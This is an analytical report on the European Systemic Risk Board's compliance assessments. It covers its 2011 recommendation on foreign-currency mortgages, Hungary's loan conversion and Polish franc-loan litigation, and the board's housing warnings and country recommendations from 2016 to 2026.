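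In the reciprocity report, five countries were marked down for the way they notified the ESRB of their own measures, mostly because they missed a two-week deadline. But all 30 were graded fully compliant on assessing whether those measures had effects abroad, which is much harder to judge. The team admitted that, without clear guidance, it had accepted most of the authorities' statements on this point. Clearer minimum requirements, which the team itself requested, might partly fix this leniency without bringing in outsiders.

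Peers sometimes reject one another's explanations. In the 2023 housing report, addressees had taken no action on four of the 18 parts, and the assessors accepted the explanation for only two of the four. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a token explanation is not enough.

Outsiders could check the assessors' work more easily if the reasons for each grade were easy to find. The first reciprocity report examined every country separately and took three years to draft, so the ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2021) appeared in December 2021 with a verdict on compliance as of June 2017. To save time, later teams explained only the less favourable grades in the main report. In 2024 the reasons for accepting inaction were in a separate annex, although a reader worried about leniency would most want to check those decisions.

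## Compliance and outcome: the 2011 recommendation on foreign-currency loans

An authority can earn a high grade for complying with a recommendation while the risk that prompted it remains. The clearest example is the ESRB's first recommendation, which the General Board adopted in September 2011. It covered foreign-currency loans, especially the Swiss franc mortgages of households that earned forints or zlotys.

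### What a weaker currency does to a mortgage

Suppose a Polish family borrows 100,000 Swiss francs over 30 years at 3% interest, when a franc costs 2 zlotys. It receives 200,000 zlotys and buys a home for 250,000. The payment is about 422 francs a month, or 843 zlotys. The same loan in zlotys at 6% would have cost 1,199 zlotys a month, so the franc loan looks much cheaper.

Then the zloty loses 30% of its value against the franc. A franc now costs 2.86 zlotys (2 ÷ 0.7), which is 43% more than before. The monthly payment rises to 1,205 zlotys and the debt to about 286,000, more than the family paid for the home. If the family earns 3,000 zlotys a month, the mortgage payment rises from 28% of its income to 40%. A zloty loan would have had about the same monthly payment, but the family would owe only 200,000.

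The payment also depends on the interest rate, which on most of these loans could change:

| Interest rate after the zloty's fall | Monthly payment | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 1% | 919 zlotys | 286,000 zlotys |
| Stays at 3% | 1,205 zlotys | 286,000 zlotys |
| Rises to 5% | 1,534 zlotys | 286,000 zlotys |

According to the annex to the ESRB's *Recommendation on lending in foreign currencies* (2011), Polish, Austrian and Romanian banks tied their loan rates to market rates, which fell during the financial crisis and offset much of the increase in monthly payments. Hungarian banks could set rates as they liked, and raised them while the forint was falling.

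A fall in the domestic currency hits every Swiss franc borrower on the same day, whereas a job loss hits one household. Banks that measured exchange-rate risk and default risk separately and added them up could understate the total several times over, because the fall in the currency makes borrowers default. If many of them then have to sell their homes, the collateral loses value too.

Borrowers chose foreign-currency loans mainly for their lower interest rates. Many had also seen their own currency strengthen for years, and some expected their country to adopt the euro soon. Western parent banks supplied much of the funding, and more cautious lenders joined in to avoid losing market share.

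### The seven parts of the recommendation

| Part | What the ESRB asked for | Addressees | Reports due |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Borrower information | Make lenders show how a severe depreciation and a higher foreign interest rate would change the payments; encourage equivalent loans in domestic currency | National supervisors and member countries | June and December 2012 |
| B. Creditworthiness | Monitor and limit the lending; allow loans only to borrowers who could withstand such shocks; consider caps based on income or home value | National supervisors | December 2012 |
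| C. Credit growth | Check whether these loans are driving excessive credit growth, and tighten the rules if so | National supervisors | December 2012 |
| D. Risk management | Issue guidelines so that banks price the risk and set capital aside for it | National supervisors | June and December 2012 |
| E. Capital | Require banks to hold enough capital against the risk; issue EU guidelines on how to do this | National supervisors; European Banking Authority for the guidelines | December 2012; guidelines by December 2013 |
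| F. Liquidity and funding | Monitor how banks fund the loans, and consider limits before the risks become excessive | National supervisors | December 2012 |
| G. Reciprocity | Apply the borrower's country's rules to banks that lend there from abroad or through branches | National supervisors | December 2012 |

Except in part F, the ESRB was concerned only with unhedged borrowers, those without foreign income or a financial contract to protect them. A Pole paid in francs can repay a franc loan even if the zloty falls. For parts B to F, countries with few such loans could do less. The ESRB made no such exception for part A, because it wanted information for borrowers in place before a problem developed.

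The addressees had some freedom over the form of their response. For example, Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, implemented the recommendation through a circular to lenders titled *Lending in foreign currencies*.

### The grades

The ESRB (2013) published its assessment that November and updated it in May 2015 to add Croatia, the European Banking Authority and a review of economic effects. Of 28 countries, 13 were fully compliant, 14 largely compliant and one, Bulgaria, partially compliant. The European Banking Authority was fully compliant.

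Hungary, Poland, Croatia and Austria all received the top grade on parts A, C, D and F. They differed on the other three:

| Country | B. Creditworthiness | E. Capital | G. Reciprocity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Fully compliant | Partially compliant | Inaction sufficiently explained | Largely compliant |
| Poland | Fully compliant | Fully compliant | Inaction sufficiently explained | Fully compliant |
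| Croatia | Largely compliant | Fully compliant | Inaction sufficiently explained | Fully compliant |
| Austria | Fully compliant | Fully compliant | Fully compliant | Fully compliant |

The assessors marked Hungary down because its authorities relied on their ordinary reviews of banks. The assessors wanted a specific capital requirement because the stock of foreign-currency loans was so large.

Compliance was weakest on reciprocity (part G), which only six countries fully or largely followed. The assessors accepted the explanations of 20 others and rejected those of Belgium and Denmark. The ESRB blamed much of this on its own design, which relied on supervisors notifying one another with no central hub. It left failures on part G out of the overall grades. Yet reciprocity was where an EU body had most to add, because foreign lenders had been able to get around national limits. Authorities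 ranked it as the most relevant aim when the ESRB asked what they had expected from the recommendation.

Accepted explanations account for more than 80 of the 196 grades that countries received on the seven parts. The Netherlands and Finland took no action on any part and were still graded largely compliant overall. On part A, France argued that the rarity of its foreign-currency loans showed that banks already offered equivalent loans in euros. This seems a reasonable inference, but the explanation was rejected. France therefore received a worse grade on that part than Poland or Hungary, whose households had borrowed heavily in Swiss francs.

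### Too late for the existing loans

The share of foreign-currency loans had been growing since at least 2004 in most of the countries concerned. National authorities took most of their countermeasures from 2007 onwards. Hungarian banks offered no franc loans after March 2010, and Hungary banned foreign-currency mortgages for unhedged borrowers that year. The European commissioner Michel Barnier thought a complete ban disproportionate. In July 2011 Hungary replaced the ban with an income test so strict that more than 99% of Hungarians would fail it.

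The ESRB acted two months later. It saw no short-term risk of another boom, although it thought one possible once economies recovered. Most of its recommendation concerned future loans. If the family in the example had borrowed in January 2008 and never missed a payment, it would still have owed about 84,000 of its 100,000 francs in January 2015. Tests for new borrowers could not reduce that debt. Parts E and F could help banks survive losses on old loans, but they did not reduce the borrowers' exposure.

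In January 2015 the Swiss National Bank stopped holding the franc down against the euro, and the franc jumped in value. Austria had received the top grade for compliance with every part of the recommendation, yet at the end of 2014 almost 96% of its households' non-euro loans were in francs. The ESRB described the country as heavily exposed.

The ESRB was less than a year old when it adopted the recommendation, so it could hardly have acted much sooner. National authorities had warned about these loans long before, in Austria in 2001, in Hungary from 2004 and in Latvia in 2007, but the ESRB concluded that such warnings "seem not to have been effective". A cheap loan could make sense for each household and each bank, and banks expected a public rescue if enough of them got into trouble. The ESRB thought lending limits based on income or home value worked better than warnings, though lenders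 abroad could still get around them.

An earlier ESRB warning might therefore have failed too. Authorities needed to limit foreign-currency lending while there were still few such loans. A compliance grade cannot show that they did not do so in time, because assessors judge only how an addressee responded to the recommendation.

### Hungary converted the loans and Poland litigated

Hungary first tried to help existing foreign-currency borrowers with a scheme that capped the exchange rate on their payments. Borrowers had signed 180,412 contracts under the scheme by October 2014, as the Budapest Business Journal reported in *MNB*, but banks still held 462,000 foreign-currency mortgages. In November 2014 parliament went further and voted to convert the mortgages into forints.

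The banks had financed or hedged the loans in foreign currency, so after converting them to forints they would need to buy foreign currency to balance their books. Buying billions of euros on the market could have pushed the forint down. Under the MNB's *Agreement between the Magyar Nemzeti Bank and the banking sector* (2014), banks bought the currency from the central bank instead. The MNB (2014) allotted them €7.83 billion at its first tender that November, almost everything they needed, two months before the franc jumped.

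The conversion took effect on 1 February 2015. According to the Hungarian Ministry for National Economy's *Law on conversion of forex loans and fair banks enters into force* (2015), the law fixed the franc at 256.47 forints. A borrower with 50,000 francs outstanding therefore owed about 12.8 million forints, instead of the 15 million owed at 300 forints per franc. The fixed rate protected borrowers from the franc's jump but did not undo their earlier losses, because it was close to the market rate of November 2014. The new loans had floating interest rates, so borrowers still faced interest-rate risk. By March 2015, franc loans made up only 4.2% of Hungarian household lending.

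The law did not cover loans made after 26 November 2010, according to UniCredit Bank Hungary's *Notice on the statutory HUF conversion of consumer loan agreements* (2015). Every loan it converted was therefore made more than nine months before the ESRB issued its recommendation, and the ESRB had not asked for conversion.

Poland passed no comparable law, and borrowers went to court, arguing that their contracts contained unfair terms. In December 2024, thirteen years after the recommendation, the Polish central bank (NBP) still described the legal risk from these loans as "the major burden" on the country's banks in its *Raport o stabilnosci systemu finansowego. Grudzien 2024* (2024). A year later, it judged in its *Financial Stability Report. December 2025* (2025) that the risk had fallen considerably.

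Parkiet's *To już koniec sagi frankowej. Ale banki mają inny problem* (2026) covers eight large listed banks. At the end of September 2026 they faced about 63,000 cases, roughly half the 2024 peak, and had reached about 170,000 settlements. They set aside 3.6 billion zlotys for these loans in the first nine months of 2026, down from 14.1 billion in the same period of 2023. Leszek Skiba, president of the Sobieski Institute, a Polish think tank, put the total set aside over the years at more than 100 billion zlotys (Morawiecka, *WIBOR gorszy niż kredyty frankowe. Podważenie umów wydrenowałoby banki z kapitału*, 2026). The whole stock of franc loans was worth slightly over 100 billion zlotys in early 2018.

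The courts were still settling basic questions in September 2026. That month the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law does not, in principle, stop a judge from offsetting what a bank and a borrower owe each other, according to Kisiel (2026) in *Frankowicze czekali na ten wyrok. TSUE rozstrzygnął kwestię rozliczeń z bankiem*.

Polish banks survived, but much of their cost came from courts siding with borrowers on a large scale. In its annex, the ESRB analysed six kinds of risk, including defaults, funding problems and contagion between countries, but not this one. The better information for borrowers that part A called for might have prevented some of the disputes if lenders had provided it before 2008.

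### Compliance is not outcome

Compliance means that an addressee did what the ESRB asked, while the outcome is what happened to the risk. Poland complied fully, but its banks still paid heavily for loans they had made before the ESRB existed. Hungary received a lower compliance grade, but a law that was not part of the recommendation removed most of the risk from its households in a few months.

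Bulgaria received the lowest grade for compliance. Its currency was pegged to the euro, and its authorities refused to treat euro loans as foreign-currency loans. The ESRB's concern was reasonable, because pegs can break, and borrowers then take the whole loss at once. But the peg held until Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, when the euro loans became domestic-currency loans. Bulgaria had a good outcome despite poor compliance, though luck may have played a part.

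### Did the recommendation limit new lending?

Defenders of the recommendation can reply that its main purpose was to prevent another boom, and that none followed. In its 2015 update, the ESRB concluded that new foreign-currency lending appeared to have been curbed. Some authorities told the ESRB that the recommendation had prompted new rules, and others said it had helped them enforce existing ones.

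The published data support this only indirectly. The ESRB had asked authorities for figures on new loans by currency, but the chart behind its conclusion shows foreign-currency loans as a share of all outstanding loans. That share falls as borrowers repay, even if banks still make some new foreign-currency loans. It can also rise without any new lending, because a weaker zloty increases the zloty value of old franc debts.

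Later Polish figures are more persuasive. Franc loans fell from over 100 billion zlotys in early 2018 to about 3.2 billion in September 2026, which could not have happened if banks had kept lending in francs on the old scale.

It is harder to say how much of this the ESRB achieved. In 2013 it acknowledged that credit was weak across much of Europe and that the recommendation had not yet been properly tested. The Riksbank's *ESRB assesses the EU member states' lending in foreign currency* also noted that banks had made few foreign-currency loans for a long time, which left little new lending for the recommendation to prevent. The ESRB suggested another assessment once the economy had recovered. The recommendation may have helped to keep lending low in countries whose rules were still loose in 2011, but in Hungary new franc lending had stopped more than a year before the ESRB acted.

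## Housing warnings and their escalation into recommendations

The ESRB made its foreign-currency recommendation after the boom had ended, and sent it to every member country. With mortgages, it tried to step in earlier and to target individual countries. It has assessed Europe's housing markets in three full rounds since 2016, and in the later rounds it also checked how countries had responded to its earlier warnings.

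In *Residential real estate sector vulnerabilities*, a speech to a European Parliament committee, Peltonen (2025) counted 18 housing warnings and eight recommendations. Each warning went to a different country, and all eight countries that received a recommendation had received a warning first.

| Decided | Published | Warnings | Country recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | November 2016 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | None |
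| June 2019 | September 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden |
| December 2021 | February 2022 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Austria, Germany |

### What the ESRB saw in each round

In 2016 the ESRB and the ECB compared risk indicators for all 28 EU countries and chose 11 for closer study. They looked at house prices, household debt and banks' exposure, then asked whether national policies or features of the local market would contain the danger. They found no significant risk in Malta. They found vulnerabilities in Estonia and Slovakia but expected existing policies and institutions to deal with them. The other eight countries received warnings.

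Most of the eight had both heavily indebted households and high or fast-rising house prices. In Austria, Belgium, Sweden and the United Kingdom, prices were at record levels and high relative to incomes, according to the ESRB's *A Review of Macroprudential Policy in the EU in 2016* (2017). The ESRB saw no direct near-term danger to the banks, which held more capital than before. It worried more about how a shock in the next five years or so would affect indebted households.

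Some of the causes were cyclical, such as demand returning after a recession. Others were structural, including tax advantages for homeowners, a shortage of homes to rent, and growing cities with little new housing. A central bank cannot change a tax law or a building code, so the ESRB addressed the warnings to government ministers, with a copy to the head of each country's macroprudential authority, and explained that the response might go beyond that authority's mandate.

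*Warning issued by the European Systemic Risk Board to Finland*, from the Finnish financial supervisor (FIN-FSA), records that the ESRB's warning included advice that Finland should legislate for new tools linked to household income.

In 2019 the ESRB extended its assessment to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are in the European Economic Area but not the EU. The most common problems in the 11 countries it wrote to were household debt, growth in mortgage lending and looser lending standards, and some also had overvalued or fast-rising house prices. The ESRB (2019) set deadlines between 2020 and 2022 for the six countries that received recommendations. It also expected the five newly warned countries to report within a year on whether they had reduced the risk. This came close to a duty to reply, which a warning does not normally carry.

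By the 2021 round, the pandemic had hurt the economy, but the housing boom had continued. The ESRB (2022) was worried about much the same things as before: rapid price growth, possible overvaluation, household debt, credit growth and signs of looser lending. It also told countries to avoid measures that would deepen a downturn. After the ESRB adopted its recommendations to Germany and Austria, but before it published them, both countries announced new measures.

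### When a warning becomes a recommendation

Canepa (2019), in *EU watchdog sounds alarm bell on housing market in 11 countries*, called warnings "an earlier stage of intervention", and the ESRB used them that way. In 2019 it sent recommendations to six of the eight countries it had warned in 2016, because it judged that they had not done enough since. It considered policy in the other two, Austria and the United Kingdom, sufficient.

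Escalation therefore depends on two judgments, one about the housing market and one about national policy. The economics blog The Unassuming Economist (2022) reported that when the ESRB reassessed the 11 countries from the 2019 round, it still rated vulnerabilities as high in five (Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) and medium in six (Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany and Iceland). Germany received a recommendation in that round despite its medium rating, while Norway, rated high, did not. The ESRB must have thought that Norway's policies were adequate for its risks and that Germany's were not.

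The ESRB can also issue a warning or recommendation to a country it previously assessed favourably. Austria received a warning in 2016, a favourable assessment in 2019, and a recommendation in 2021 without a second warning first. Slovakia twice avoided a warning because the ESRB was satisfied with its policies, then received one in the third round.

The ESRB cannot escalate beyond a recommendation. In 2022 it noted that vulnerabilities had persisted in Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden despite recent measures. All five already had recommendations, so the ESRB could only keep assessing and publishing grades.

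The process is also slow compared with a housing boom. Countries warned in September 2016 received recommendations 33 months later, and their last reports were due in October 2022. House prices had risen for most of those six years, and the market was already weakening by the final deadline. The ESRB could have issued recommendations immediately. Starting with warnings let governments choose their own remedies, but it also gave those that did little almost three years before they received a recommendation.

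### The grades

The ESRB published compliance reports on the six recommendations of 2019 in February 2022 and September 2023, after an initial assessment in 2021. It published its report on Germany and Austria in July 2024. These were the overall grades:

| Country | February 2022 (position in October 2021) | September 2023 (position in October 2022) | July 2024 (position in June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
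| Belgium | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | |
| Denmark | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | |
| Finland | Partially compliant | Fully compliant | |
| Luxembourg | Fully compliant | Fully compliant | |
| Netherlands | Partially compliant | Largely compliant | |
| Sweden | Largely compliant | Fully compliant | |
| Germany | | | Fully compliant |
| Austria | | | Fully compliant |

Three countries improved between the first two reports, and only Denmark fell back. Some of the improvement was real. For example, Finland's supervisor had only urged lenders to be careful in 2021, but it then recommended that, from January 2023, loan payments take no more than 60% of a borrower's net income, calculated as if most loans had an interest rate of at least 6% and a term of no more than 25 years.

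But the two reports also covered different parts of the recommendations. In February 2022 the ESRB graded Finland materially non-compliant for failing to create a legal basis for binding income-related limits. It did not grade that part again in 2023. The law still did not allow such limits, so the assessors gave no weight to the part that asked the authorities to use them. Finland therefore received the top grade even though its parliament had not yet done what the ESRB suggested in 2016.

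Germany and Austria had to report again by 30 June 2025. The ESRB's annual report lists no assessment of the German or Austrian housing recommendations, either completed in the year to March 2026 or expected during the rest of 2026. The July 2024 grades are therefore the latest, and they describe the two countries as they were in June 2023.

### Luxembourg had to pass a law first

When Luxembourg received its recommendation in 2019, it had proposed but not adopted a law on borrower-based measures, according to Delano's *Lux faces medium term vulnerabilities real estate sector*. The ESRB asked the country to create the legal basis, use non-binding limits in the meantime, and then introduce binding ones. It also asked for changes to taxes and housing policy.

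The authorities skipped the non-binding limits to concentrate on the law, and the assessors accepted this because the law followed soon afterwards. In January 2021, more than four years after the warning, Luxembourg introduced binding limits on loans relative to the value of the home, with different limits for different types of borrower. The limits applied to banks, insurers and other professional lenders.

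A limit of this kind is weaker when prices are rising fast. If it is set at 80% and the price of a flat goes from €500,000 to €1 million, the largest permitted loan rises from €400,000 to €800,000, even if the buyer earns no more. A limit tied to income would stop this, but Luxembourg decided against one, arguing that it could deepen the downturn at a time of rising interest rates and high inflation, since higher rates raise every borrower's payments and would push more of them over the limit.

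The argument was reasonable in late 2022 but weaker for 2021, when borrowing was cheap and prices were still rising. The assessors graded the limits largely compliant and suggested that income-related limits might help, because household debt was about 180% of income.

Luxembourg did better on structural policy. It had introduced or proposed taxes on unused land and empty homes, more public money for affordable housing, and smaller tax advantages for property speculation. The ESRB graded this part fully compliant, although Luxembourg still listed household debt and excessive house price growth in its own evidence as among the main dangers to its financial stability.

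### The Dutch government refused and Sweden's supervisor explained

The Netherlands had gradually lowered its limit on mortgages from 106% of the home's value to 100% in 2018. That still allowed a buyer to borrow the whole price, and the ESRB asked for a lower limit.

The Dutch Ministry of Finance replied that the coalition agreement ruled out lowering the limit, because that would make it harder for first-time buyers to enter the market. At the time, the Dutch central bank described banks and households as particularly vulnerable to a fall in house prices. The assessors rejected the ministry's explanation because the ministry had not produced any assessment showing that a lower limit was unnecessary. In later discussions, the Dutch side said that affordable housing was a government priority and did not dispute the assessors' conclusions about financial stability.

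The government was more willing to change taxes. It brought forward a cut in mortgage interest relief to 2023, ended a tax exemption on gifts for buying a home, and raised taxes on rental property. But one tax advantage for people who have paid off most of their mortgage will not end completely until 2049. The government also planned to build 100,000 homes a year until 2030, although builders had completed only 74,000 in 2022.

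The assessors graded these structural measures fully compliant. They had decided to judge only whether such measures went in the right direction, without asking whether they would be enough to reduce the risk. This choice helped the Netherlands a great deal. The limit on mortgages, the central bank's capital requirement and the structural measures each counted for a third of the grade. The first scored 0.125, all of it for reporting on time, and the other two scored 1:

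(0.125 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.71

The country was therefore largely compliant overall, but it refused the one request that would have directly limited how much new buyers could borrow against their homes.

Sweden also declined to tighten its mortgage rules but received the top grade. Its financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, already limited mortgages relative to the home's value and had two rules on repayment. It surveyed new borrowers and tested how they would cope with higher costs. The test found that about 5% might be unable to cover their expenses from income towards the end of 2023, and almost 14% in a much worse economy. Banks had been checking whether applicants could afford interest rates of 6% to 7%, so most borrowers still had some room in their budgets.

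These figures gave some cause for concern, because the share of single borrowers who would run a deficit if they lost income, for example through unemployment, had tripled in a year. But the ESRB had asked Sweden to tighten its limits only if monitoring showed that a significant or growing share of new borrowers might be unable to pay, and it accepted the supervisor's conclusion that most could pay.

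Unlike the Swedish supervisor, which gave reasons about risk, the Dutch ministry based its case on who should be able to buy a home. A government may legitimately accept more financial risk to help young buyers, and voters can remove that government if they disagree. But the ESRB's standards largely exclude this argument. The assessors insisted that tools like the mortgage limit should mainly serve financial stability, so a minister who openly makes the trade-off will probably get a worse grade than a supervisor who can point to favourable data.

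### Germany raised buffers but left borrowing limits unused

The ESRB asked Germany for a limit on mortgages relative to the home's value, more bank capital, better monitoring, and income-related limits if the monitoring showed they were needed. It also asked Germany to give its authorities, by June 2025, the legal power to set binding income-related limits.

Germany substantially tightened its capital requirements for banks. From February 2023 its financial supervisor, BaFin, required them to hold a general buffer of 0.75% and a further 2% against mortgages. BaFin sized the mortgage buffer to cover losses if house prices fell 30% and unemployment rose sharply. Together the two buffers preserved about €23.9 billion of capital in the banking system.

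Germany introduced no limits on borrowers. In January 2022, while the market was still growing strongly, BaFin and Germany's Financial Stability Committee publicly urged banks to lend cautiously. They later pointed out that the average new loan had fallen from 83% of the home's value in 2019 to 73% in the second half of 2022. The figures came from a single credit broker, although a BaFin survey showed the same trend. The authorities attributed the decline mainly to higher interest rates, which led lenders to require larger deposits and borrowers to put in more of their own money.

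The data on income were worse. A mid-2022 survey found that loan payments were taking a larger share of borrowers' income, but lenders had used inconsistent definitions. BaFin and the ECB also found pockets of risky lending that they could not measure properly. The authorities argued that this was too little evidence for even a non-binding limit, and the ESRB accepted their inaction on both kinds of limit as sufficiently explained.

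Avoiding a precise limit is sensible when the figures are unreliable, but the authorities were responsible for getting better data. The ESRB had warned Germany in 2019, yet regular data collection from lenders began to produce figures only in May 2023, a month before the report was due. Accepting poor data as a good enough reason not to act would give an excuse to authorities that are slow to collect better data.

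The grade also seems to conflict with a separate assessment of housing risks in 2023, in which the ESRB judged that Germany only partially met its criteria for adequate policy. The compliance report of July 2024 mentions this finding but still grades Germany fully compliant. Both judgments can be right, because an authority can justify each omission and still end up with too little protection.

Germany halved the mortgage buffer to 1% in May 2025, citing a more stable housing market and declining risks.

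### Austria's supervisor had the power and used it

Austria did almost the reverse, setting strict limits on borrowers but adding no new buffer for mortgages. Its financial supervisor, the FMA, introduced binding rules in August 2022, eight months after the ESRB adopted its recommendation. A mortgage could cover at most 90% of the home's value and run for at most 35 years, and loan payments could take at most 40% of the borrower's income. A household earning €4,000 a month that wanted a €300,000 home would need at least €30,000 of its own money and could pay at most €1,600 a month on loans.

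Banks could exceed a limit on up to 20% of their lending, and small loans for renovation were exempt. In April 2023 the FMA also eased the rules for bridging loans, which people use to buy a new home before selling their old one. Banks that broke the rules faced heavy fines.

The share of risky new loans fell. The assessors noted that people could avoid the rules by borrowing through a housing company, but judged this possible loophole to be small. They also accepted Austria's reasons for not adding a capital buffer for mortgages: banks already faced rising general buffers, the risk in existing loans was moderate, and the new limits were working.

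That last reason stopped applying in 2025, when the limits expired. That July, Austria introduced a 1% buffer against property risk, but it covers loans to construction and real estate companies, not household mortgages. The top grade from July 2024 therefore rests partly on rules that are no longer in force. The assessors had encouraged Austria to consider capital measures if its borrower limits proved ineffective, but did not discuss what should happen if the limits lapsed.

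### What higher interest rates changed

The ESRB had feared a sudden shock to indebted households, and from 2022 those households faced a sharp rise in interest rates. Annual growth in EU house prices slowed from 10.2% in late 2021 to 3.6% a year later. New mortgage lending dropped, and prices in the six countries with 2019 recommendations fell markedly. Peltonen later described the correction as orderly.

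The ESRB warned against treating higher interest rates as a solution. Higher rates discourage new borrowing but do not reduce existing debts, and they make many of those debts harder to pay. Danish household debt, for example, stood at 241% of income in 2021, the highest in Europe, and interest-only loans made up 47% of outstanding mortgages. When the ESRB reassessed the region in February 2024, it found that risks had stopped growing or were growing more slowly in most countries. But accumulated risks remained significant, and its overall assessment of most countries had not changed since 2021.

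The rate rise also makes the later compliance grades harder to interpret, because it reduced risky lending while authorities were explaining why they had not restricted it. The German authorities could point to lower borrowing relative to home values even though they had not set a limit. The assessors took account of the economic cycle, and a strict new limit in a falling market could have made matters worse, but that reason for not setting one no longer applies once the market recovers.

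In July 2025 Peltonen told the Parliament that house prices were rising again in several countries, mortgage lending was recovering, and cyclical risks were starting to build up while household debt remained high. According to the news agency Lusa (2026), the ECB said in May 2026 that prices were outpacing incomes in some markets and that the risk of a severe fall in euro area house prices had increased slightly.

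The ESRB's list of public warnings contained no new housing warning in August 2026. Countries are better equipped than they were in 2016. Peltonen counted 24 EU countries with at least one borrower-based measure in force.

### Analysis and power in different hands

In several of these countries, the institution that understood the risk could not impose the remedy. The ESRB had foreseen this and wrote to ministers in 2016. But limits on borrowers are unpopular, so writing to the ministers who could impose them was not enough.

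Denmark's grades reflect this division. The Systemic Risk Council (2016), the Danish body that monitors such risks, agreed with the ESRB's original warning to the government. In the 2023 report, Denmark was fully compliant on monitoring its housing market but materially non-compliant on both parts that asked it to act on the results. A ministry sent the reply, which was late. Denmark had held an election on 1 November 2022, the day after the deadline, and a caretaker government was in office.

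Finland and Luxembourg each needed a new law before their authorities could use the tools the ESRB wanted, and Germany needed one for binding income-related limits. In the Netherlands the limit already existed, but the governing parties had agreed not to change it. Supervisors and central banks that could act alone were often much faster. Austria's FMA took eight months, and Belgium's central bank issued its non-binding lending standards within four months of the ESRB's decision. These timings do not show how much of this the ESRB itself brought about.

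Experts who have the power to act may still not use it. BaFin chose to make a public appeal rather than limit German mortgages, and Sweden's supervisor saw no need to tighten its rules. It is also not obvious that experts should have the final say on who may buy a home. Peltonen pointed to a now-common compromise that lets banks exceed the limits for a small share of loans, so that some can go to young buyers with few savings.

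The ESRB grades each country as a single unit, which makes it harder to see who is responsible. The Dutch central bank's capital requirement, for example, raised the Netherlands' grade even though the government had refused to lower the mortgage limit. The compliance reports already name the authority that answered for each part. Grading each authority separately would show the Dutch parliament that its central bank had done what the ESRB asked and its finance ministry had not.

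Peltonen also called for a basic set of borrower-based measures in EU law, with enough flexibility for national differences. This would help in countries where authorities lack a legal basis for them, but it would have made less difference in the Netherlands, where the government had such a measure and chose not to tighten it.

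## Do public warnings change policy or behaviour?

By July 2025 the ESRB had sent housing warnings to 18 countries, and 24 EU countries had at least one borrower-based measure in force. Some of these governments would have acted without a warning, so the measures can't all be attributed to the warnings.

A warning could persuade an authority to adopt a limit or buffer that it would otherwise have rejected or postponed. To test whether it did, researchers need some idea of what the authority would have done without the warning. A record of the authority's plans from just before the warning would help, as would data from a similar country that received no warning.

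Investors might also react to a warning by selling shares in banks with large mortgage books, which is fairly easy to detect because prices move within days. Lenders might react too, but changes in lending are harder to trace. Researchers would need data on individual loans, ideally from banks that lend in both a warned country and an unwarned one, so that they could compare the same bank's decisions in each.

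Households might respond to a warning by borrowing less, moving their savings or becoming more willing to accept limits on mortgages. The best evidence of these effects would come from an experiment in which researchers randomly choose who reads the warning.

### Warned countries can improve when the warning does nothing

The ESRB warns countries where risk looks high and policy looks inadequate. Its *Methodologies for the assessment of real estate vulnerabilities and macroprudential policies* (2019) sets out a framework for rating countries on both. An unusually high risk reading is often partly temporary, so it tends to fall later whatever the authorities do.

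Suppose six countries track the share of new mortgages that exceed 90% of the home's value. In 2020, a price war between banks pushes the share 10 percentage points above its usual level in countries A and B, while a lull pushes it 10 points below in E and F. A board warns every country where the share is above 32%. By 2022, these swings have faded and higher interest rates have lowered the share by 5 points everywhere, but the warnings have had no effect.

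| Country | Usual share | 2020 | Warned? | 2022 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | Yes | 25% | −15 |
| B | 25% | 35% | Yes | 20% | −15 |
| C | 30% | 30% | No | 25% | −5 |
| D | 25% | 25% | No | 20% | −5 |
| E | 30% | 20% | No | 25% | +5 |
| F | 25% | 15% | No | 20% | +5 |

The warned countries improve by 15 points, and the others, on average, do not improve. An analyst who subtracts one change from the other to remove the effect of interest rates would still attribute all 15 points to the warning. With several years of earlier data, the analyst would see the mistake, because A and C have the same usual level and both end at 25%.

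Interest rates are a bigger problem in practice because a rise hurts some countries more than others. It most affects households with large variable-rate debts, and heavy household debt is one reason the ESRB issues warnings. Subtracting the change in unwarned countries would then remove only part of the rate rise's effect on warned countries.

Some countries had also started to act before they received a warning. According to Dierick, the ESRB assessed in 2016 whether each country's policies were appropriate (suited to the nature and timing of the risk) and sufficient (likely to reduce it significantly without much harm to the wider economy). It found Belgium's existing measures appropriate but possibly insufficient, because house prices had long been rising and household debt was growing rapidly. A government that has already taken measures and sees the problem growing may well add more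 without a warning.

Selection can also make warnings look less effective than they are. If the ESRB warns countries whose governments it expects to do too little, it will mostly be warning reluctant governments. Of the eight countries warned in 2016, six received recommendations in 2019 because the ESRB thought they had not done enough, and a seventh, Austria, received one in 2021. That is a poor record, but these governments might have done even less without the warnings.

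Researchers cannot easily measure the effect of the ESRB's 2016 warnings by comparing the warned countries with those that narrowly escaped one. The ESRB spared Estonia, Malta and Slovakia because it was satisfied with their policies or saw no significant risk, so they differed from the warned countries in the things a study would need to hold constant. Three countries are also too few for a statistical test.

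In a 2019 follow-up report, the ESRB reviewed how risks and policies had changed in the eight countries it warned in 2016. Such a review can help the board decide which countries need a recommendation, but it cannot measure the effect of the warnings because it covers only countries that received warnings.

Researchers can sometimes get around these problems. Finadium, a financial trade publication, describes a study by ESRB researchers of bans on short selling (betting that a share price will fall). Regulators tend to impose bans to protect vulnerable banks, so a simple comparison would make the bans look harmful. The researchers matched banks under a ban with others of similar size and riskiness. They also used regulators' readiness to impose bans in 2008 to predict the 2011 bans, which reduced the influence of the banks' 2011 condition on the result. Banks under a ban still had a higher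 probability of default and steeper falls in share prices. A similar study of housing warnings would have much less data, because only 18 countries have been warned.

### What very high compliance proves

Dierick, who works for the ESRB's Secretariat, wrote that "a very high compliance rate is observed" in practice. He gave no figure, but the ESRB's published grades mostly support him:

| Recommendation and year of assessment | Addressees graded | Fully or largely compliant |
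|---|---|---|
| Foreign-currency loans (2015) | 28 | 27 |
| Real estate data gaps (2021) | 31 | 31 |
| Housing, six countries (2023) | 6 | 5 |
| Reciprocity (2024) | 30 | 30 |
| Housing, Germany and Austria (2024) | 2 | 2 |

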